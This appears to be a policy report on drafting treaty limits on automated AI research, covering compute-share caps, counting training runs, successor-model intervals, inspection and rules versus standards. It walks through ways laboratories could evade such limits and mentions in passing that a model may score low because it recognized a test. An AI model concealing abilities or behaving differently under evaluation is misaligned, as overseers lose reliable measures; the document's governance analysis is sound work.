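The 10% in these examples has nothing behind it except easy arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues' model offers one way to connect a share to the feedback loop that worries people. In the model, the work that AI researchers contribute depends on *C*^γ × *K*, where *K* is the compute used to run them, *C* is their capability, and γ measures how much better models count compared with more copies. If a laboratory spends its money wherever it gets the most research per dollar, then

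gain in research effort from one more point of capability ≈ γ × *S*

where *S* is the share of all research spending that goes on running the AI researchers. The points are those of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. Dividing 0.15 by these values gives an *S* between 50% and 100%, so a drafter might conclude that any cap well below half would be safe.

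That conclusion would be premature. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate, from engineers' reported productivity, that each point currently adds about 9%. The same formula would then put *S* between 30% and 60% already, yet they think the real share is probably still low. These estimates are inconsistent, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the whole calculation as very rough. A cap would also make *S* understate how much research depended on AI, because a laboratory that wanted more agents than the treaty allowed would get more research from an extra dollar spent on agents than from a dollar spent on anything else.

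### Dollars, operations or chip-hours

An activity's share of computing power depends on the unit used to measure it. Denain and Wu note that spending is not the same as FLOP performed, because research jobs wait, crash and leave chips idle more often than a final training run does. They assume that the first stage of training achieves 15 to 35% of a chip's top speed, while reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of inference, achieves 5 to 20%. If agents use 10% of chip-hours and run at 10% of top speed, while everything else runs at 30%, the agents account for only 3.6% of FLOP performed.

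Dollars are a worse measure, because prices vary and companies may own some chips and rent others. The compute costs Z.ai disclosed, for example, cover services it bought from other companies but not its own hardware. Chip-hours are the easiest to check, because an inspector can count the chips and multiply by the hours. But a newer chip does more in an hour than an older one, so a treaty would need to list a weight for each type of chip.

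The treaty would also have to count compute by who uses it. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX rents out data center capacity to Anthropic and Google, among others. If the treaty counted compute by owner, research by Anthropic's agents on those rented machines could count against SpaceX's allowance.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could check such totals. A data center would keep a register of what its chips did, and inspectors would rerun some of the declared jobs in a data center that both sides trust to see whether they match the register. The operator would then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a breach. Similarly, under *Article VII* of MIRI's treaty, in the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, operators declare their workloads, inspectors continuously verify total chip use,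 and the treaty body may rerun declared jobs at its own facility.

Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data center "a tall order". Even if one existed, rerunning a job would confirm which program ran and how much compute it used, but not who thought of the experiment or whether an agent was working for a researcher or a customer. The inspector would depend on the laboratory's records of accounts and approvals for that information.

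### A clause on compute

The example clause below combines a share of computing power with an absolute amount. "Experiment" and "chose" have the same meaning as in the clause on unattended work.

> In each calendar month, an entity may use no more than 10% of its research compute for automated AI research, or the amount in the Annex, whichever is lower. Each Party shall prohibit and prevent entities in its jurisdiction from exceeding this limit. Compute means chip-hours, each multiplied by the chip's weight in the Annex. An entity's compute includes every chip-hour it uses, whoever owns the chip, and entities under common control count as one. Research compute is the compute used to train or test AI models, to generate data for training them, or to run AI agents that work on any of these. It excludes idle chips and compute used to run models for customers. Automated AI research is the research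 compute that runs AI agents, or that goes to experiments and data-generation jobs that no named person chose. The facility shall record the category of each job before the job starts and may not change it later. A job that belongs to more than one category, or has none on record, counts in full as automated AI research. Months follow Coordinated Universal Time, and a job that spans two months counts in each for the hours it ran in that month. Within ten days of the end of each month, the facility shall report the total for each category, and shall show inspectors the jobs that make up any total.

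Suppose the Annex sets the amount at 6 units, and people chose all the synthetic data jobs in the hypothetical month. The laboratory used 8 units for automated research but was allowed only 5, so it exceeded the limit by 3 units. The laboratory no longer gains by counting product use as research, because the clause excludes product use. If research compute triples, the share alone would allow 15 units, but the laboratory would still be limited to 6 under the Annex.

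The length of the reporting period matters. With a yearly period, 10% of the laboratory's research compute would be 60 units, enough to run automated research on the whole cluster for 20 days. With a daily period, a crash in a large training run would reduce the total used to calculate the share, which could put a laboratory over its limit even though it had done nothing wrong. A month is a compromise, and a burst of automated research within the month matters less the lower the Annex amount is.

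The weakest point is again that an engineer can log an agent's idea as her own choice. If she does this for all 5 units of the agents' experiments, the measured share of automated research falls from 16% to 6%. She can't hide the 3 units that run the agents this way, because the agents use those chip-hours whoever gets credit for the ideas. A drafter who expects this evasion could cap the compute for running agents separately, but would then give up limiting the agents' experiments through their compute.

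Monthly totals would also reveal to inspectors the size of a laboratory's research effort, which Chan and colleagues rate among the most sensitive information. A company might prefer to report only that it had stayed under the limit, but then nobody could check its calculation of the share.

### Research that fits on eight chips

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that eight H100 chips were enough for about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a figure that Scher cites. The paper lists 36 improvements to pre-training, the main first stage of training, and estimates the compute used in the original research for each. A limit on total operations equal to the compute that trained the 2019 model GPT-2 would also have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

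One of the 36 was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Its inventors used a single machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine of the innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of computing the same result. Some of these needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across machines, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, so a limit on the number of chips would catch it, but a limit on total operations would not.

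A share cap does little to limit research on this scale. Eight chips running all month use 5,760 chip-hours, about 0.01% of the hypothetical laboratory's research compute. An allowance of 5 units would cover more than 860 such projects at once. Even an absolute cap low enough to stop them inside declared facilities would not address undetectable clusters elsewhere.

Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though he does not think this makes progress unmanageable. His estimates leave out failed experiments, unpublished work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and much of the later testing at larger scale. The hardware used for each innovation has also been growing by about 2.1 times a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and a 5-unit allowance would cover only six such projects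 running all month. But researchers under a cap would probably look for ideas that need less compute, as Barnett points out.

Scher replies that finding an idea takes less compute than showing that it works. Practitioners report that many ideas succeed in small experiments but scale poorly, so a laboratory has to test the promising ones with far more compute, which is easier to detect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this argument. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made pre-training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations on small models, they could account for a factor of less than 10, and they estimated that other innovations would contribute a further factor of less than 10.

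The rest seems to depend on scale. In their experiments, a Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the older design at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding level. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute in use in 2023, they attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct (measured on a logarithmic scale) to the Transformer and a better balance between a model's size and its training data, both of which have benefits that depend on scale. The extrapolation is long, since their largest models had about 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

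The Transformer is evidence for both sides. It helped most at large scale, as Scher's reply would predict, but its inventors developed it on one machine. A cap on compute might therefore delay the use of an agent's discovery without preventing the discovery. The length of the delay is unclear because nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute slows AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure whether researchers' labour can replace experimental compute, and they call it inconclusive.

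The draft clause does not even guarantee a delay. If an agent finds a better training method on eight chips and an engineer chooses the large test that confirms it, the test counts as human research. To count it as automated, inspectors would have to trace where the idea came from, and the only evidence might be in the agent's notes. The test is much easier to detect. On 10,000 chips it would use 1.68 million chip-hours in a week, and an inspector could find a job of that size in the scheduler's log without knowing whose idea it was.

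## Limits on training successor models

The fourth kind of limit applies to the training of a successor model, which is a new or substantially changed AI model that an earlier model helped to produce. A treaty can ban such training above a certain size, require notice of it, or restrict how often it happens. A drafter might limit the training job itself because a very large job shows up in a cluster's log whether a person or an AI came up with it.

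A training run is easier to date and count than unattended work, because it has a start time, a number of chips and, at the end, a file of weights. The clause on unattended work needed rules for adding up hours, resetting the count and deciding when two tasks are one. Large runs are also few. A random sample of jobs will probably miss a single forbidden one, but if the rule covers only the largest jobs, an inspector can sort the log by chip-hours and check the top twenty.

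The drafter still has to decide when a training run begins, when a changed model counts as a new one, and how much AI help makes the run automated.

### When a run begins

Suppose a laboratory reserves 10,000 chips on 1 March and spends three weeks on small trial runs. The main run starts on 22 March, crashes on 26 March, and restarts from a saved copy the next day. A duty to give notice "before the run" could mean before 1 March, 22 March or 27 March.

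Every trial is a training run under MIRI's definition because it optimizes an AI's parameters, so notice of the main one is due before 22 March. The draft doesn't specify whether the restart is a new run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, treat a model's life as starting with the large pre-training run, after any smaller experiments. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing a compute threshold or of learning that it will. An inspector would have to reconstruct from plans and emails when the company learned this. A treaty could more simply date a run from when the scheduler first gives chips to the job, and treat a restart from a saved copy as the same run.

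### What sets off the limit in three existing texts

Scher and colleagues wanted to limit what a trained model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so MIRI's draft limits training FLOP. It forbids any run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need a report in advance and the inspectors' approval. Smaller runs need neither. For post-training, which is any training after the main first stage, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP.

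The lower limit for post-training mainly targets models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of them, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, but it might stop them from changing the models much. The draft therefore classes any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training.

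Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also sets its ban at 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21, but it applies these thresholds to AI systems rather than training runs. States would have to prohibit developing, possessing or using any system above the cap. Taken literally, this would outlaw the 50 to 100 existing models above it.

The EU's rules deal most directly with when a modified model becomes the responsibility of the company that modified it, though they don't ban training. The Commission presumes that a model is "general-purpose" if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a model is in the most capable class, whose providers have extra safety duties. A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification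 uses more than a third of the original's training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this one-third threshold is high so that most fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower set of data, stays outside these obligations.

| Text | What the limit attaches to | Thresholds | What happens above them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | A training run | 10^22 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training; 10^24 | Notice and approval above 10^22; a ban above the other two |
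| Miotti | An AI system | 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP | Regulation above 10^21; a ban above 10^24 |
| European Commission | A model or, for outside modifiers, the modification | 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP; a third of the original's compute | Documentation; safety duties above 10^25 |

The texts count FLOP differently. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, the Commission counts every operation equally, and MIRI's draft uses the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A run of 10^24 operations in 8-bit format counts as 10^24 FLOP under both MIRI's draft and the Commission's method. Under Miotti's definition it counts as zero, or as 2.5 × 10^23 if an inspector converts by the number of bits. A run of 10^24 operations in 32-bit format counts as 10^24 FLOP for Miotti and the Commission, but as 2 × 10^24 under MIRI's draft, which is twice the draft's limit.

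### How much AI help makes a run automated

None of the three texts makes its threshold depend on whether an AI system helped with the training. A limit on successor models seems to need such a test, but the obvious ones work badly. If any help counts, the limit covers every large training run at Anthropic, because Claude writes most of the company's code. If only launching the run counts, a developer can avoid the limit by having an engineer launch it. A test based on the share of decisions that agents made would depend on the same kind of doubtful ratings that make Anthropic's R&D Automation Index unsuitable for a prohibition.

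The drafter can instead apply the limit to every large training run and require the laboratory to declare which models helped. This is broader than necessary, because it also limits runs designed entirely by people. But such runs are probably already rare at the leading laboratories, and inspectors would not have to decide whether a person or a model came up with each idea.

A limit on the size of each run doesn't stop the feedback loop. Suppose a laboratory trains a model from scratch with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, has it design a second model of the same size, and has the second design a third. Every run is below 10^24 FLOP, and the laboratory could continue indefinitely. Slowing the loop requires a minimum interval between generations, such as Amodei's waiting period.

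### Training that doesn't look like a single run

#### Fine-tuning

The Commission's threshold of a third of the original model's compute is clear, but it applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. If the original provider keeps training its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model however much compute is used. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes such training as "never a new model". Copying this rule would leave a serious gap in a treaty on successor models, because the laboratories people worry about mostly improve their own models.

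The test also depends on what the modifier knows. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a modifier that knows this figure could use up to a third of that amount, 10^24 FLOP, before becoming a provider. If a modifier can neither learn nor estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes a third of a standard threshold. For a model below the most capable class, this is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. A modification using 10^24 FLOP could therefore be exactly at the limit or 30 times over it, depending on whether the modifier could learn or estimate the original model's training compute.

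An outsider could also modify a model in stages. Four changes to DeepSeek-V3 of 9 × 10^23 FLOP each would total 3.6 × 10^24, more than the original training, but each would stay below the one-third threshold. The Commission does not say whether successive changes by one company count together toward that threshold.

#### Reinforcement learning that never stops

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. A laboratory could continue this training indefinitely, updating the model every day while people and agents use it. The run would then have a start but no end, and no particular day on which a new model appears.

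A limit on total FLOP can cover long training runs on a few chips because the total grows for as long as the chips run. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100 chips running at a realistic speed would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. At the same speed, they would pass 10^23 after 73 days. An inspector can calculate each date from the number of chips and the start time. The treaty should also require a new notice whenever the total passes the amount the laboratory declared, since otherwise one notice on the first day could cover years of training.

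#### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's own training can be very small. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) puts the data for distilling the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at about 800,000 samples, compared with the 15.6 trillion tokens (word fragments) used to pre-train Llama 3. Suppose each sample is 5,000 tokens long and the student has 70 billion parameters. The Commission gives a rule of thumb for training compute, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens:

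*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D* = 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP

MIRI's draft requires a report only at about six times that amount, although the student model may have gained much of the teacher model's skill.

The Commission's counting rules partly cover training a student model on a teacher model's output. If the data are not public, the student's total includes the compute used to generate them and any samples the company discarded. It does not include the compute used to train the teacher. A treaty could include it, but then any student of an existing frontier model would exceed a 10^24 cap. Even a model trained only on web pages learns from some AI-written text, so the treaty would also need to define how much of a teacher's output makes a model its student. Requiring the laboratory to name the teacher seems more workable, though it wouldn't limit anything by itself.

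#### Merging

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. This takes almost no computing power, and since averaging doesn't optimize anything, a laboratory could argue that it is not a "training run" under MIRI's definition. The Commission counts the compute used to train the original models toward the merged model's total.

When models are merged, adding up their training totals can count the same computation twice. Suppose a laboratory trains a base model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, fine-tunes two copies with 10^23 FLOP each, and then merges them. Each copy has a total of 7 × 10^23 FLOP, so simple addition would give the merged model 1.4 × 10^24 and put it over a 10^24 cap. Only 8 × 10^23 FLOP went into it, because both copies share the base model's training. The rule has to count each training run once, even if several of the models being merged descend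 from it.

### Five runs under one cap

A laboratory can get around a cap on single training runs by splitting the training into several runs, for example five runs of 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, each starting from the weights that the previous one produced.

| Run | FLOP in this run | Total along the chain | Under a 10^24 cap per run | Under a 10^24 cap along the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 | Kept | Kept |
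| 2 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 | Kept | Kept |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 7.5 × 10^23 | Kept | Kept |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 10^24 | Kept | Kept, exactly at the limit |
| 5 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.25 × 10^24 | Kept | Broken |

If a developer trains a model in five successive runs, each using a quarter of the cap and starting from the model the previous run produced, the final model has had 25% more training than the cap was meant to allow. The cap therefore has to apply to the total training across the chain of models.

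MIRI's draft has a partial defence, because runs 2 to 5 are each over the 10^23 FLOP limit if they count as post-training. The laboratory could reply that all five runs are pre-training, since it hasn't yet adapted the model to any particular task. An inspector could answer that five runs on the same weights are a single "computational process" under the definition of a training run. Both arguments fit the definitions, and the articles with the definitions and limits have no rule for adding up runs. The laboratory could also avoid this dispute with a pre-training run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP and four post-training runs of 9 × 10^22, which add up to 1.26 × 10^24 although every run is below the limit for its kind. Each run would still need approval, so the inspectors could refuse the last one, but at their discretion rather than by applying the cap.

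The Commission's rules come closer to cumulative counting. They treat a provider's later training as part of the same model, so the compute it uses is added to the model's total, which the provider must monitor throughout the model's life. If a model starts from existing weights, the compute used to train those weights counts too. Treating later training as part of the same model helps make the EU text a good counting rule, though it also makes the text a poor test of when a new model exists.

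Precision matters near the limit. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, which is sensible for deciding who has to file documents. After run 4, though, an estimate of 10^24 could mean anything from 7 × 10^23 to 1.3 × 10^24. Most of the uncertainty comes from one term in the Commission's hardware formula:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips, times the length of the run in seconds, times the top speed of each chip, times the share of that speed actually achieved. A run on 1,000 H100s for 30 days comes to 1.28 × 10^24 FLOP if the share is 50% and 9 × 10^23 if it is 35%. An inspector can count the chips, time the run and look up the top speed, but would need the laboratory's own measurements for the share achieved. The treaty can avoid this by counting every chip at top speed. This would overstate the work done, by a factor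 of two to three in this example, so the drafter might want to raise the cap to match.

### What a permitted run may contain

A treaty can also restrict the methods used in training runs below the cap. Under MIRI's draft, a run above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors check the training code against it. Scher points out that a full-sized run using a secretly developed method needs a large cluster, which the treaty body probably knows about. An inspector who finds an unlisted method in the code therefore has evidence of forbidden research that she could not have detected while it was happening. The same check would catch a method that an AI agent discovered on eight chips, even if an engineer had claimed it as her own. It would not catch a method that the laboratory used only on a hidden cluster.

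The list needs a rule for how different a method must be to count as new. A changed learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) is presumably a setting, while a new optimizer is a method, with many cases in between. MIRI's draft allows the treaty body to approve a set of small modifications before the run begins, which avoids some disputes. A list could also block new methods of making models safer until someone added them.

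To check training methods, inspectors must look at a laboratory's most valuable secrets. MIRI's draft treaty requires the laboratory to submit its training code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the treaty body shares information about declared runs with the United States and China. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, keeps the information inside the treaty body unless it finds a violation. Companies would probably accept the website version more easily, but rival governments would have to trust the treaty body's judgement. Scher's automated code review would reduce what inspectors see under either version.

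Scher suggests limiting code to 5% of the training data to keep new models from becoming good enough to automate research. Inspectors would verify which data the laboratory used and then classify them as code or not. Sorting the data need not take much compute. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes filtering the training data for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering took about 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1% of the roughly 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP used for training. Proving to an outsider that the laboratory trained on the declared data is harder, and Scher says the methods for this need more research.

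The 5% limit on code in training data needs its own counting rule, because adding up tokens across a model's training runs weakens it. Suppose a laboratory pre-trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, of which 4% are code, and then post-trains it on 50 billion tokens that are all code. In total, 450 billion of the 10.05 trillion tokens are code, or 4.5%, so the model complies, even though the post-training may make it a skilled programmer. The limit should therefore apply to each run separately as well as to the total. The drafter also has to decide whether a model's own attempts during reinforcement learning count as training data. If they do, a model that practises programming exercises will quickly exceed 5%.

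A limit on code would do little if an earlier model could teach its successor the same skills in prose. Scher mentions restrictions on AI-generated data, such as limits on how much a training run may contain, which models may produce it and what subjects it may cover. Of these, a rule about which models may produce the data is closest to a limit on successors, and inspectors could check it against a laboratory's records.

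Scher's other condition is a low score on tests of AI research skill, but he cautions that nobody can currently establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. A high score shows that a model has an ability, but a low one may only mean that the testers used a poor prompt or that the model recognized the test. The tests also take place after the model has been trained. They may be more useful for detecting violations. If the treaty has frozen compute and methods, a sudden jump in scores suggests that somebody has broken a rule, though Scher notes that the field has no strong basis for predicting how much a given run should improve a model.

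### A clause on successor models

The wording and numbers below are illustrative. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop the leading laboratories from training new models at their current scale, so a treaty meant only to slow them down would need a higher cap with the same counting rules. The clause on approval steps covers human approval of large runs.

> Each Party shall prohibit and prevent any entity in its jurisdiction from training a model whose total compute exceeds 10^24 FLOP. A model's total compute includes every training run that shaped its weights, the weights it started from or any weights merged into it. It also includes the compute that AI models used to generate its training data, including discarded data. Each run counts once. For a model that existed before this Treaty, the count starts at zero and the limit is 10^23 FLOP. Compute is the number of chips assigned to a job, multiplied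 by their top speed listed in the Annex and by the time the job held them. A run begins when the scheduler first assigns chips to it, and a restart from a saved copy continues the same run. At least 30 days before a run that would take a model's total above 10^22 FLOP, the entity shall notify the treaty body of the start date, the starting weights, the total so far and the compute it expects to use. It shall give a new notice 30 days before exceeding the declared amount. Each notice shall name every AI model that wrote or changed the training code, chose the settings, or generated or graded the training data. The run may not begin until 90 days after the weights of each named model last changed. The facility shall record a digital fingerprint of the weights at the start and end of every run. If the facility cannot show where the starting weights came from, the model's total counts as above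 the limit.

If the laboratory with five runs followed this clause, it would report a planned total of 1.25 × 10^24 in its notice for the fifth run, and the treaty body would have 30 days to object before any breach.

The 90-day interval applies to the launch date of a training run. If model B's weights last changed on 1 March, a run that names B may begin on 30 May at the earliest. B could spend the whole interval writing its successor's code, which Amodei's waiting period would forbid, but an inspector can check a launch date in the scheduler's records much more easily than she can check what B was working on. If each new model then takes 60 days to train, a generation lasts at least 150 days, so a laboratory can produce no more than two or three generations a year. A model whose weights never stop changing would never complete the interval, although the laboratory could save a frozen copy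 and use that instead.

The fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights, lets an inspector confirm that one run started where another ended without seeing the weights. A laboratory could defeat it by changing a few weights slightly and declaring that the run started from scratch. The inspector could detect this from the training log, because a model that starts from random weights makes almost random predictions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its average error (cross-entropy loss) on the first step is close to ln 100,000, or about 11.5, while a trained model's is usually nearer 2 or 3. If the log of a run declared as starting from scratch begins at 2, the declaration is false. The laboratory could also forge the log, so the inspector might need to watch the laboratory repeat the first few steps.

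The list of contributing models is harder to verify. A laboratory could leave out a new model that had written half the training code, name an older one instead, and start the run without waiting out the 90-day interval. Software records might expose this because they show which model operated each agent account, but an engineer can still submit the new model's code under her own name. The compute cap would still limit the run, since it applies no matter who wrote the code.

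The cap will weaken even if everyone obeys it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years after the treaty takes effect could produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. The treaty would therefore have to restrict the research behind those gains or provide for lowering the cap.

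## Choosing between precise rules and broad prohibitions

The draft clauses above all count something, such as agent-hours, chip-hours or the days since a model last changed. This makes them possible to inspect, but it also lets a laboratory get around them, usually by having an engineer sign off on an agent's decision. A drafter could instead try to forbid what people worry about, with a clause such as "No AI system shall improve AI systems outside effective human control." An engineer who signs whatever the agents suggest would probably breach that clause, but her company's lawyers could dispute the meaning of "effective" at length.

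### Who settles the meaning, and when

Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content the lawmaker settles in advance, from standards, whose content somebody settles afterwards. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of bans on driving faster than 50 miles per hour and on driving recklessly. The legislature sets the speed limit before anyone drives, while a court decides whether a particular drive was reckless after it has happened.

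Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. People are also more likely to do what the law wants if they can cheaply find out what it is. The choice therefore depends partly on how often a question comes up. If a precise definition cost $10 million more to negotiate than a vague one, and each case under the vague one cost an extra $50,000 in experts and hearings, the precise definition would pay for itself after 200 cases. Questions about unattended agents would reach that number quickly. A question about a new kind of AI system might come up once in ten years, and a rule written for it in advance would probably be wrong.

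Kaplow treats the level of detail as separate from the choice between rules and standards. A limit of 24 unattended agent-hours is a simple rule, and a 300-page annex of limits is a complicated one. A judge applying a standard may likewise have to weigh two factors or twenty. A short treaty can therefore still have precise rules.

Who applies a standard matters more than how much work it takes to apply. Abbott and colleagues note that American law can forbid "conspiracies in restraint of trade" because courts have spent a century working out what that means. Few international agreements have such a court, so the states bound by a vague norm mostly interpret it themselves, and no legislature can overturn a self-serving reading. In the weapons talks, for example, Russia's position is that each state should decide the forms of human control. Abbott and colleagues rate the arms treaties between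 the United States and the Soviet Union as highly binding and highly precise, with little authority given to anyone else, which makes sense because neither rival would have accepted a judge.

A precise limit can permit behavior that a vague rule would discourage. Abbott and colleagues observe that a "drive slowly" sign might slow down drivers who normally do 50, while a limit of 55 would not. Similarly, a laboratory whose agents work alone for six hours could read a ceiling of 24 agent-hours as permission to add 18 more.

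According to the US State Department's manual, which Abbott and colleagues cite, commitments made in very general terms, without criteria for performance, often reflect an intention not to be legally bound. A promise of "effective human control" might attract signatures because states would not expect it to bind them.

### What closer checking gives away

An inspector who must judge whether people control a project needs to see far more of it than one who counts chip-hours. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that such exposure is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating without weakening the state being watched, and often no level of access does both.

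After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it feared that the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany was militarily weaker. The most successful agreement of that period limited only the building of capital ships, the largest warships, which spies could count without being given access. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could watch from outside.

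Coe and Vaynman's model gives a condition for an agreement that the parties monitor only from outside. Without the discount they apply to future payoffs, it is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that outsiders notice an attempt that has not succeeded. *S* is what the agreement saves by avoiding a war or an arms race, and is the most one side can offer the other for complying. *G* is how much better off a side that cheats is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying.

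Suppose λ is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. Cheating is worth 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. If outsiders notice half of the unsuccessful attempts, the left side is 0.55 × 10 = 5.5, which is more than 4, so the agreement can hold. If they notice a fifth, the left side is 0.28 × 10 = 2.8 and the agreement fails.

Wording can affect τ as much as satellites do. If a leaked log shows 60 unattended agent-hours, a state bound by the 24-hour rule has little room to argue, but one bound by "effective human control" can claim that the log shows nothing wrong. If other governments are then unsure, the effect is much the same as if nobody had noticed. The model also assumes that monitoring never leads to accusations against a state that has complied. That is reasonable for missiles, but a broad prohibition on research would produce many false accusations.

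Precise rules let inspectors work from farther away. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, checking that no truck leaving the gate carried a banned SS-20 missile.

Computing clusters are less convenient because the same cluster may run permitted research, commercial products and military programs. An article in the online magazine War on the Rocks argues that even narrow reports leak information over time. A series of totals can show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and better AI analysis will extract more from the same stored data. The article proposes monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else, in a way the inspected party can check, but says nobody knows whether this would work against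 a determined state.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful about special hardware that could confirm facts about a data center's computations without revealing them. They judge that governments could not verify rules on such computations today but could after about five years of serious effort. Such hardware can report only facts defined beforehand, so it would suit a precise rule far better than a ban that depends on who was really in control.

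### Five hundred projects

Suppose a treaty body examines 500 research projects in a year, and 5 of them are in breach. It could apply a broad test, such as whether agents appear to be steering the work, or a narrow one, such as whether the log records more than 24 unattended agent-hours. With illustrative percentages, the broad test catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 10% of lawful projects, while the narrow test catches 40% and wrongly flags 0.5%.

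| | Broad test | Narrow test |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches flagged | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |
| Lawful projects flagged | 0.1 × 495 = 49.5 | 0.005 × 495 ≈ 2.5 |
| All flags | 54 | About 4.5 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8%, or one in twelve | 45% |
| Breaches missed | 0.5 | 3 |

The broad test classifies nine out of ten projects correctly, but eleven of every twelve projects it flags are lawful, because lawful projects outnumber breaches by 99 to 1.

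A treaty body that treated every flag from the broad test as an accusation would soon lose its credibility, and any government could then dismiss any flag, including the correct ones. If the projects were spread evenly over ten laboratories, with 50 at each, a laboratory that had done nothing wrong would have a 99.5% chance of at least one flag a year under the broad test and a 22% chance under the narrow test.

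The broad test would also require more staff and expose more secrets. If three inspectors need two weeks to follow up a flag, 54 flags take 324 inspector-weeks, or about seven people's work for a year, compared with 27 inspector-weeks under the narrow test. Judging who steers a project also takes expertise, which could be expensive to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors would also look inside nearly 50 lawful projects to find four or five breaches.

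The narrow test misses three of the five breaches, and it would probably miss more over time, because a laboratory that knows the limit can rearrange its work to stay within it. If that cut the share of breaches caught from 40% to 10%, the test would catch an average of half a breach a year while still flagging 2.5 lawful projects, so only one flag in six would be correct.

These results depend on breaches being rare. If 50 of the 500 projects were in breach, half the broad test's flags would be correct. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and a treaty body could find out only by investigating some of the projects that neither test flagged.

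A broad test is therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for deciding who broke the treaty.

### How earlier texts drew the line

#### A purpose tied to quantities

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 comes closest to making a purpose checkable. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement. Inspectors can therefore check intent indirectly, for example by finding that a pesticide plant holds forty tonnes of a substance that no pesticide contains.

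The Chemical Weapons Convention's three lists of chemicals, known as schedules, determine what states must declare and which plants inspectors routinely visit, but they don't limit the ban itself. In 2018, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. The schedules didn't include Novichok agents at the time, but the substance was already a chemical weapon under Article II. States added such agents to the schedules the following year.

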